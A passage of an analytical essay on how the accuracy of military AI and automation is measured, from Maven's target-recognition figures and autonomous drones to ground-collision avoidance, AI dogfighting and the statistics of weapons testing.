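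Some simple geometry shows why the angle matters. Radar, like a low sun, leaves a shadow behind whatever it illuminates, and the length of the shadow on flat ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the angle. For a tank 2.2 metres high:

| Angle of the radar below the horizontal | Use in the tests | Length of the tank's shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | Training | 7.2 m |
| 15° | Standard test | 8.2 m |
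| 30° | Extended test | 3.8 m |
| 45° | Extended test | 2.2 m |

A program trained on shadows about seven metres long will recognise a vehicle with an eight-metre shadow but may fail when the shadow is two metres long. The bright echoes from the vehicle also change with the angle. Many kinds of program have scored above 95% in the standard test, but their scores usually drop at 30 degrees and much further at 45.

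Even the standard score can overstate how well a program recognises vehicles. The training and test images often showed the same individual vehicles on the same ground, and researchers later found that programs could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. A program that relied on the ground in this way would fail when the vehicle moved somewhere else.

Like a new radar angle, snow and camouflage remove patterns the program relied on or add ones it never learned. Camouflage is harder to prepare for because an enemy can change it in response to what the program has learned.

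### Right a quarter of the time, and 90% confident

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a failure of this kind in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). An experimental program had performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Its testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence score was about 90%.

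The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy measured in testing that later fell in combat. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test on a second set of data. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two sets. MSTAR's extended tests can isolate one change at a time, but Simpson's account doesn't show which of these three changes hurt performance. He also didn't say how many images were used, or how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

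Simpson was more worried by the confidence than by the errors. An operator who looked only at recommendations scoring above 80% would have expected to exclude the doubtful ones. If most of the program's answers scored about 90%, most would have passed that threshold, and about three in four of those would have been wrong. People are overconfident too, as the face-matching experiment showed, but a person who has only seen missiles from the side may notice that an overhead view is unfamiliar. A classifier doesn't do this unless engineers add a separate check for unfamiliar images.

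Simpson blamed the training data. Collecting better data is harder for armed forces than for makers of driverless cars, because engineers can film pedestrians from every angle but can't easily film Chinese or Russian missiles that way. Many engineers therefore generate artificial training images from the few real ones. These can supply the missing angles if they resemble what the real sensor would record.

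### What Maven's 60% measured

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to help analysts search drone video. It has since grown into several products, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes two that people often confuse. Maven Smart System is a map-based platform, built mainly by the data company Palantir, on which officers view intelligence, choose targets and assign weapons. The recognition models, which other companies supply, find objects in the images and feed their results into the platform. Any accuracy figure for Maven therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular task.

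The best-known figures have also become vaguer with repetition. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, relays Bloomberg's report that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for the software, which dropped to 30% in snow. Two years later, Livingstone refers to "objects" rather than a tank, and says the software falls below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also refers to objects, and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. Neither of these broader accounts indicates that anyone repeated the test on a wider range of objects.

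Other figures from Maven's history cover quite different tasks:

| Task | Conditions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, vehicles and types of building in drone video, 2017 | Middle East | about 80% |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Various kinds of image | about 60% (soldiers 84%) |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Snow | 30% or less |
| Unspecified models, date not given | Afghanistan | 70% |
| The same models | Philippines | 30% |

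The first row, from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, describes the programme's first software a week after its combat trials began. Telling a person from a building is much easier than identifying a tank, so the table does not show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024. The last two rows come from *Point, click, destroy*, which says that the models struggled with people standing in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

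A developer can improve such a score by making the task easier. Manson described an early case in Democracy Now!'s March 2026 interview *The AI War on Iran*. Microsoft, one of the companies building the models, found it too hard to separate finer categories and reduced the list to two, "people" and "vehicles". Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, though the object might cover as few as three pixels. A program that labelled every human figure "person" could be right every time without helping anyone decide whether the person was a fighter. Manson stressed that this case does not represent today's models.

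### Did the soldiers do better?

The soldiers' 84% and the software's 60% don't show which was better at telling tanks from other objects, because neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. If the soldiers wrongly called 16% of other objects tanks, their sensitivity (d') was 2. Software that found 60% of the tanks would have had the same sensitivity, but a stricter threshold, if it wrongly flagged 4% of other objects. If it flagged 16% or more, it was worse than the soldiers at telling tanks from other objects.

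Secondhand accounts of Bloomberg's figures leave out whether the software and the soldiers saw the same images, and how long the soldiers had. They also include no score for soldiers in snow, who may also have done worse. The software's drop from 60% to 30% therefore shows that it performed worse in snow, but not that its gap with the soldiers widened.

The comparison also leaves out the images that nobody looks at. According to CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. An analyst who recognises 84% of tanks does so only in the images they examine. If software searches every image and finds 60% of the tanks, analysts working alone would have to examine 71% of the images to find as many. Analysts who can examine only a tenth of the images will find about 8% of all the tanks, and the less accurate software will find seven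 times as many. The software will also produce false alarms from the whole archive, which someone has to check.

The Army developed Maven Smart System largely for this gain in speed. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied its use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. With the system, about 20 people could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In that time, an analyst could spot an obvious mistake in a box drawn around a tank but would struggle to establish who was using a building.

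Probasco also describes how soldiers noticed that an algorithm's performance was degrading as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. The developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, so they could correct a fault within months. In a war, a fault that appears with the first snowfall may need to be corrected sooner.

### Maven in the war with Iran

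The United States used Maven Smart System on an unprecedented scale against Iran in 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said her reporting showed that American forces were using both computer vision and language models through Maven Smart System.

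No accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but its evidence is about speed and staffing rather than accuracy. According to O'Connor, former officials said that the AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. A system can do that and still have almost any error rate. The Patriot software, for example, followed its rules when it classified a descending Tornado as a missile.

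The recognition models are probably better than they were when soldiers outperformed them at finding tanks. Manson dates much of the improvement to American support for Ukraine from 2022, when the models had to find Russian equipment in an unfamiliar landscape. In one case, the United States passed on the location of what it believed was a mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. Targets may also have been easier to find in Iran than in Ukraine. Livingstone suggests that Iran's fixed military installations were far less concealed than most positions on the Ukrainian front. A high success rate in Iran would therefore be weak evidence of how Maven would perform against a camouflaged army in a forest.

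The number of targets struck does not measure accuracy either, because it includes wrongly chosen targets. Even if only 1% of the 13,000 were wrong, about 130 strikes would have been mistaken. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

### A vehicle is not yet a target

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to Livingstone.

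If that account is right, the missile probably flew where its operators sent it. A test of guidance would count the strike as a hit, and a test of image recognition might not count it at all, because the mistake was already in the database. Former officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* likewise traces the strike to failures in ageing databases. But when Livingstone wrote in late March, more than 120 members of Congress had asked whether Maven was used to identify the school and had no official explanation. The Decoder mentions an inexpensive safeguard, favoured by some targeting experts, in which software would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This would help because the map's errors are largely independent of those in the military database.

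An earlier strike shows the same gap between finding an object and choosing a target. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

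This was a success as object detection, and on a measure like the tank test it would have raised Maven's score above the humans'. If the survivor was telling the truth, it was also a false alarm that killed two civilians. Someone wrongly inferred that a vehicle near the compound was hostile, but nobody would have made that mistake if the software had not detected the vehicle. Software that finds more objects gives people more chances to misjudge them, even if it never mislabels anything.

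Shabibi's investigation also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
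| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five is small enough to be due to chance. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, these figures can't show that Maven caused harm, but they are evidence against the claim that it visibly reduced harm.

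### Guiding a drone through the last stretch

In Ukraine, both sides use recognition software for a narrower job, guiding small attack drones on their final approach to a target. A pilot flies the drone by radio, watching the view from its camera. Jamming is often worst near the target, and the signal also weakens as the drone descends. With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and the software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone into it without needing the radio link.

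CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need almost seven drones per hit without guidance and between one and two with it. The gain is plausible, but its meaning depends on whether the percentages count every drone launched or only those that come close enough to attack. Some drones crash, lose their signal or get shot down on the way. If the higher figure counted only drones that arrived, and half of the guided drones did, a 75% success rate would fall to 37.5% of launches. A drone with a small warhead can also hit a tank without disabling it.

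Now suppose that both figures are rates per launch, 15% for piloted drones and 75% for guided ones, and that guidance is immune to jamming. The 60-point gain could still have very different causes, depending on how many piloted flights the jammers ended:

| Piloted flights lost to jamming | Pilots' hit rate with a clear signal | Gain from resisting jamming | Gain from better steering |
|---|---|---|---|
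| 80% | 75% | 60 points | none |
| 70% | 50% | 35 points | 25 points |
| 50% | 30% | 15 points | 45 points |
| None | 15% | none | 60 points |

In the first row, the software steers no better than a pilot whose screen stays clear. A fibre-optic cable, which some drones trail behind them to carry the pilot's signals, would give the same protection from jamming without recognition software. To find out which row is closest to the truth, researchers would need to compare software-guided drones with piloted ones that never lost their signal. A source who spoke to CNN about Ukraine's long-range drones, quoted by York, also described AI mainly as a way to stay accurate under jamming. Those drones compare the terrain below with stored data, so they can navigate without satellites.

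In every row, a person has already chosen the object to attack, so none of the gain comes from better judgement about what to attack. If the pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the ambulance.

Software does much worse when it has to find the target itself. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. If a drone found half of the targets and hit 75% of those it found, it would hit fewer than 38% of all targets, before counting attacks on the wrong objects. Matviyuk's figure is one developer's impression, but he has little commercial reason to understate what automation can do. His company leaves the final decision to a human operator to protect civilians, though he wants to reduce the operator's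 role over time.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. For the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone experts, who said the Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where it selected the object to strike, most likely the propane tanks, without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

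The evidence for autonomy comes from the wreckage of this drone and others. The drones had no antennas, so nobody could have been steering them by radio. But an ordinary drone flying to preset coordinates would not need antennas either, so the strongest evidence is the unencrypted data on their small, commercially sold Nvidia computers. Ukrainian officials said the data included terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone had learned to attack. Nvidia identified the hardware from photographs but did not confirm the software. The account of the software comes from Ukraine's side in the war, though its details are specific and the outside experts found it credible.

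The drone never reached the tanks because, The Insider reports, it failed to get around a building near the gas station. It may therefore have recognised its target correctly but killed three people because its flight control failed. The operators themselves chose a civilian gas station as the target. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city against pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres.

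| Step | Who or what carried it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the gas station | Russian operators | A civilian site |
| Selecting an object there | Software | Probably the propane tanks, as trained |
| Flying to the object | Software | Hit a wall nearby |

As with the two cruisers, a single count of errors would hide this division. The attack also doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody outside Russia knows how many of these drones its forces have launched. Ukrainian officials have recovered some that did not explode, but the wreckage can't show how many hit their intended targets. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine's former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians, but it gives no count of flights.

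Kramer reports an argument that weapons should one day be required to carry such software, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot check what it will hit. That benefit depends on what the software has learned to recognise. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, and nothing in the published account suggests that it would have aborted its attack if people were standing beside them. If it had flown past the building and hit the tanks, its operators could have recorded a successful test, even though the explosion might have killed more people.

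## Flying the aircraft: ground-collision avoidance and simulated dogfights

Automation on American fighters has its best record against people in flying, the step at which the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently failed. One program, in service since 2014, pulls jets out of dives and has saved at least a dozen pilots by official counts. Another beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020. Both programs owe much of their success to the task they were given. The ground is mapped and does not move, and the dogfighting program received its opponent's exact position.

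### Deaths in undamaged aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or focused on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Mayer's *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, written before automatic ground-collision avoidance reached the fleet, reports that these crashes had destroyed 87 aircraft and killed 69 people since the F-16 entered service in 1979.

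The Air Force first tried warning pilots. Amy Burns, who managed collision-avoidance work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. Pilots who had lost consciousness couldn't respond to a warning, and others ignored or switched off systems that alerted them too early.

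An automatic ground-collision avoidance system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 it asked Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the evidence. In Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016), he said the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". He collected data on flying hours himself and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

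### How the system takes over

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in five steps on the F-16:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, GPS and motion sensors place the aircraft on the map, and the computer draws a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. The computer continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment.
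4. When the recovery path is about to touch the profile, arrowheads converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the jet is clear, the pilot gets control back.

The pilot can override the system, or help it by pulling harder. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 G.

Predicting the recovery path is better than sounding an alarm at a fixed altitude, as a little geometry shows. A 5 G pull leaves roughly 4 G to bend the flight path upward, so the jet follows an arc with a radius of about speed² ÷ 4g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height it loses is that radius multiplied by (1 − the cosine of the dive angle):

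| Speed | Height lost from a 20° dive | Height lost from a 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mph | 90 ft | 750 ft |
| 600 mph | 360 ft | 3,000 ft |

The real figures are larger because the jet needs time to roll upright and build up the force of the pull-up. An alarm set at 3,000 feet would go off throughout any low-level flight, while one set at 400 feet would be useless in a fast, steep dive. The F-22 has a simpler version with a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot chooses.

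### Why it waits so long

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, list three design rules: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots will switch off a system that endangers or annoys them. They define a nuisance alert as one that is "inappropriate or unnecessary" in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a nuisance-free activation mathematically. Among other conditions, the recovery must push at least one control to its permitted limit before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because if a gentler recovery would have been enough, the system could have waited.

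Test pilots dived at the ground from many angles to find out how long Auto GCAS could wait before acting. They did not want to leave themselves less than about 1.5 seconds to react, so the engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained. In signal detection terms, the scores of deliberate and accidental dives hardly overlap at that point, because a pilot who is awake and paying attention will almost always have pulled up already. The system can therefore use a very strict threshold without missing many real emergencies. Few problems in identifying aircraft or vehicles offer such a clean separation.

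The overlap is greatest when pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, as they do when strafing. A test-squadron pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, recalled three nuisance activations in 1,000 flying hours and said strafing had caused many complaints early on. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year, that rate would produce 360 nuisance activations annually, far more than the number of pilots saved since 2014. That is tolerable because a false alarm usually only interrupts a manoeuvre, and the pilot can cancel the automatic pull-up, whereas a miss kills the pilot and destroys the jet. A weapon that fired on friendly aircraft as often as this system gives false alarms would be intolerable.

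### What counts as a save

Saves are harder to count than crashes because each one requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G, and his instructor watched the jet dive and then pull out. The instructor did not know at first whether the software or the student had recovered it. They worked out afterwards, from the recording of the student's head-up display, that it was the software.

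The Air Force Safety Center reviews possible saves in this way, using flight data and other records, and a review can take up to three months, according to Asia Times. Its task is harder when the pilot helps. Three F-22 incidents, described in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, led to different counts:

| Incident | What happened | Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
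|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | An alert sounded at 1,540 ft and the pilot recovered without further help | Save | Not counted |
| June 2020 | The software pulled the jet out of an inverted dive at about 600 mph | Save | Save |
| March 2021 | The software took over in a 42° dive at about 800 mph | Save | Not counted |

The 2016 case is the weakest of the claimed saves. The jet was descending at 9,400 feet a minute and would have hit the water about ten seconds after the alert, but the pilot might have noticed in that time. The Safety Center called it a save partly because the jet would probably have gone below its 1,000-foot floor, which does not mean it would have crashed. Lockheed, which helped develop the system and would benefit from a higher count, relied on a separate Pentagon analysis that confirmed only the 2020 incident.

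Lockheed counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives totals of 11 and 12. Neither organisation dates its total, so the lower one may be older. Adding the disputed F-22 incidents to Lockheed's figure would give 13 to 15 aircraft.

### Saves without a crash rate

The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. Mayer gave the same percentage as the aim before the system entered service, so it looks like a forecast rather than a measured result. To confirm it, researchers would need to count the crashes that occurred with the system working. With 12 F-16s saved, even one such crash would lower the observed success rate to 92%.

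LeClair and colleagues write that Auto GCAS has significantly reduced the rate of ground collisions in military fighters. That is very plausible, given the saves and the failure of the earlier warnings, but no official before-and-after comparison of rates per flight hour appears to be public. The fleet also adopted the system gradually, and about a third of F-16s still lacked it when Popular Science asked the Safety Center.

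Two later crashes show why the failures are hard to count. In April 2018 Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force display team, blacked out during a looping manoeuvre. He was incapacitated for five seconds and began to recover about one second before impact, according to Air Force Times (2018). In December 2020 Captain Durwood Jones died on a night training flight over Michigan. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* reports that his GPS degraded shortly after take-off and that he decided to realign his navigation equipment in flight.

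Either crash would count against Auto GCAS only if the jet carried it and the pilot had it switched on. Jones's case raises a further difficulty, because the system needs GPS and motion data to determine the jet's position. If a navigation fault disabled it, a pilot could die without the system having attempted a recovery. That death would appear in a count of crashes in equipped aircraft but not in a count of failed recoveries.

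The test record has the same limit. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, which is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 450. This is strong evidence that the recovery works once it begins, but weaker evidence that the system will begin one in every real emergency, because the test pilots were diving on purpose in aircraft that engineers had just checked.

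The software takes over only after the pilot has missed the last safe moment to act, so it is being compared with pilots who are usually unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Pilots do the rest of the flying and nearly always avoid the ground without help, so even a perfect record would not show that the software flies better than humans in general.

### Five fights in a simulator

Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because the aircraft moves. The laboratory has also developed software to prevent mid-air collisions in training. The two jets exchange data, and the software selects a coordinated escape from nine manoeuvres. This works only if the other aircraft carries compatible equipment and its pilot wants to avoid the collision, neither of which will be true of an enemy.

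In August 2020, the AlphaDogfight trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested automated flying against an opponent. Eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16, and the winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. They fought five times with guns only, each time from a different starting position. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the program won all five fights while staying within the F-16's physical limits. Banger never got a shot on target, even after he changed tactics in the last fight.

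The program had what Aviation Week's *DARPA* calls "perfect-state information" about both aircraft. Real pilots have to estimate an opponent's position and speed by eye or from sensors, and can lose sight of the opponent, as the F-22 pilot did in 2021. Exact data also made the program's fine control more valuable. Fortune (2020) lists the program's more accurate aim as a strength. It also quotes Colonel Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA official in charge, as saying that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

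The program also flew straight at its opponent, which would have broken the rules of a real training fight, according to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. A simulated collision kills nobody, but Banger had spent his career under rules that forbid such passes. Whether the tactic is a bad one depends on the setting. Suppose a head-on tactic wins 90 fights in 100 and ends in a collision in the other ten, while a cautious one wins 60 and loses 40. In war, the head-on tactic would lose 10 of one's own aircraft instead of 40. In training, where the shots are simulated, it would destroy 20 aircraft, two in each collision, and the cautious tactic would destroy none. The 5–0 score cannot show which tactic is better without a judgment of how much a collision should count.

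### The X-62A, and the score nobody published

DARPA moved from the simulator to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA (2023) reports that programs from four developers had flown the jet, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if necessary. In September 2023 the X-62A fought several practice dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16.

This time the program had to stay within the aircraft's limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey the training rules, and respect weapons zones and clear lines of fire (DefenseScoop, 2024). DARPA said that the program never violated human norms for safe flight. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* adds that no safety pilot had to intervene in 21 test flights. Engineers sometimes revised the software within a day, so this record may cover several versions of the program.

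Officials would not say who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such programs could be tested safely, and that asking about the winner "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance". That is a fair description of an early flight test, but without a score, the most useful comparison with 2020 is impossible. Heron's program won in 2020 while making passes that the training rules forbid. A score from 2023 would have indicated how much of a program's advantage remains when it has to obey those rules.

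The results published since then are also mostly about safety. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes a May 2024 flight in which the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 mph while pursuing a crewed jet. That September, the X-62A was used to test software that keeps any pilot, human or machine, within set limits by continually adjusting the pilot's commands, more strongly as a limit gets closer. With an altitude floor, for example, it might allow a descent of 100 feet a second at 1,000 feet above the floor but only 10 feet a second at 100 feet above it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success on all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying throughout, so the tests did not show how the software would handle a learned program's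 commands.

A large gap remained in 2025. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A did not yet combine its programs with real sensors, enemy interference or uncooperative opponents. Engineers closed part of the gap in April 2026, when a program used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that such test aircraft had typically relied on simulated targets and sensor data, which are much less noisy.

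Lockheed calls the 27 intercepts successful but does not say how many the program attempted, so its success rate is unknown. Lockheed also does not say how hard the T-38 tried to escape, or how well a human pilot would have done with the same sensor. There is still no published score for a live fight between a program and a person.

The people running the test had also chosen the target. The T-38 was a friendly aircraft playing an enemy, and the program's job was to reach a good position against it. The rules about weapons zones and lines of fire concern when a shot is safe to take, so a program could obey all of them while attacking an airliner. The crew of the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 after misidentifying it, an error that better flying or aim would not have prevented.

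## How many trials a comparison needs, and what tests leave out

Test pilots could put the ground-collision system through 1,670 recoveries because each one cost little more than fuel. A missile interceptor destroys itself when it works, so its testers get only a handful of trials a year, too few to establish much about rare errors.

### When nothing goes wrong

Imagine that a weapon makes n independent decisions in a test and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians stop putting a result down to luck when its probability falls below 5%. The highest failure rate that a clean run still allows is therefore the p that satisfies:

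(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

A single failure raises that requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 30,000-trial tests.

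The rule of three gives only an upper limit, about 3/n. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, so the 1,670 recoveries without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 450, rather than 1 in 560.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Comparing two failure rates is harder, because chance affects both counts. With n trials on each side, a machine that fails 1% of the time and a crew that fails 2% of the time will differ by 0.01n failures on average. The standard deviation of that difference is about √(0.0295n), where 0.0295 is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98. In the usual two-sided 5% test, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For 80% of tests to pass that mark, the average difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 2.8 in all:

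0.01n = 2.8 × √(0.0295n), so n ≈ 2,300

The machine would then fail about 23 times and the crew about 46 times. The same method gives very different requirements for other pairs of rates, though the first row needs an exact calculation because the numbers are so small:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 3% and 52%, as in DASH 3 | about 15 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
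| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 |

A small trial can detect a gap as wide as the one in DASH 3, so the main doubts about that result concern whether the comparison was fair. For rare and fatal mistakes, the number of trials is also a problem. With 200 trials on each side, a test would miss the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% about nine times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be accurate, but the crew could still be failing twice as often as the machine.

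Testing the machine and the crew on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the crew made twice as many mistakes as the machine, including all of the machine's, about 800 shared cases would be enough. Sharing cases would reduce the number needed by almost nothing if their mistakes were unrelated.

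### Seven targets in a year

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports every year on major weapons. DOT&E's *Patriot*, which covers fiscal year 2013, describes five flight tests in which the system hit all seven targets, four ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles. For seven trials without a miss, the exact equation gives a miss rate of up to 35%. An earlier report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, covers 2005 and lists five flight tests, two of which failed.

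At seven targets a year, 2,300 trials would take about 330 years and 30,000 would take about 4,300. At an illustrative $4 million per interceptor, 30,000 shots would cost $120 billion, not including the targets.

In one of the 2013 tests, a launcher fault stopped an interceptor from taking off, and a backup flew instead. That year's tests had no failures if counted by target, but one failure in 12 attempted launches.

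Live firings mainly measure misses. Testing for false alarms is much cheaper, because friendly aircraft can fly past a battery that cannot launch while its computer records how it classifies them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month in 2003, so a large air force could record 30,000 passes. These would not be fully independent, since many would involve the same aircraft, routes and transponders, but they would show far more about the risk to friendly pilots than seven intercepts can.

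### What each kind of test adds

Developmental tests come first. Engineers run the weapon under controlled conditions to see whether it meets its specification, and they can change one thing at a time to find the cause of a fault. These tests rely on the specification describing the real threat. The software in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado met its specification, but the specification itself was flawed.

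Operational tests use ordinary soldiers, so they can expose faults in training and procedure that engineers working alone would miss. DOT&E found that a Patriot test in 2012 and 2013 showed inadequate training for complex engagements, as two earlier tests had. Many experienced operators had left the test unit for units about to deploy, so the operators' skill varied widely. Some of the prescribed engagement procedures also made the system perform worse, which was the fault of whoever wrote them, not of the operators or the software.

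Applying operational test results to combat requires assuming that the test unit resembles the units that will fight. DOT&E wanted future test units to have a representative mix of skill, and it wanted targets launched unannounced within long time windows. Hawley considers staying alert through hours when nothing happens one of the hardest parts of the job, and a crew that knows when the target will appear doesn't have to do it.

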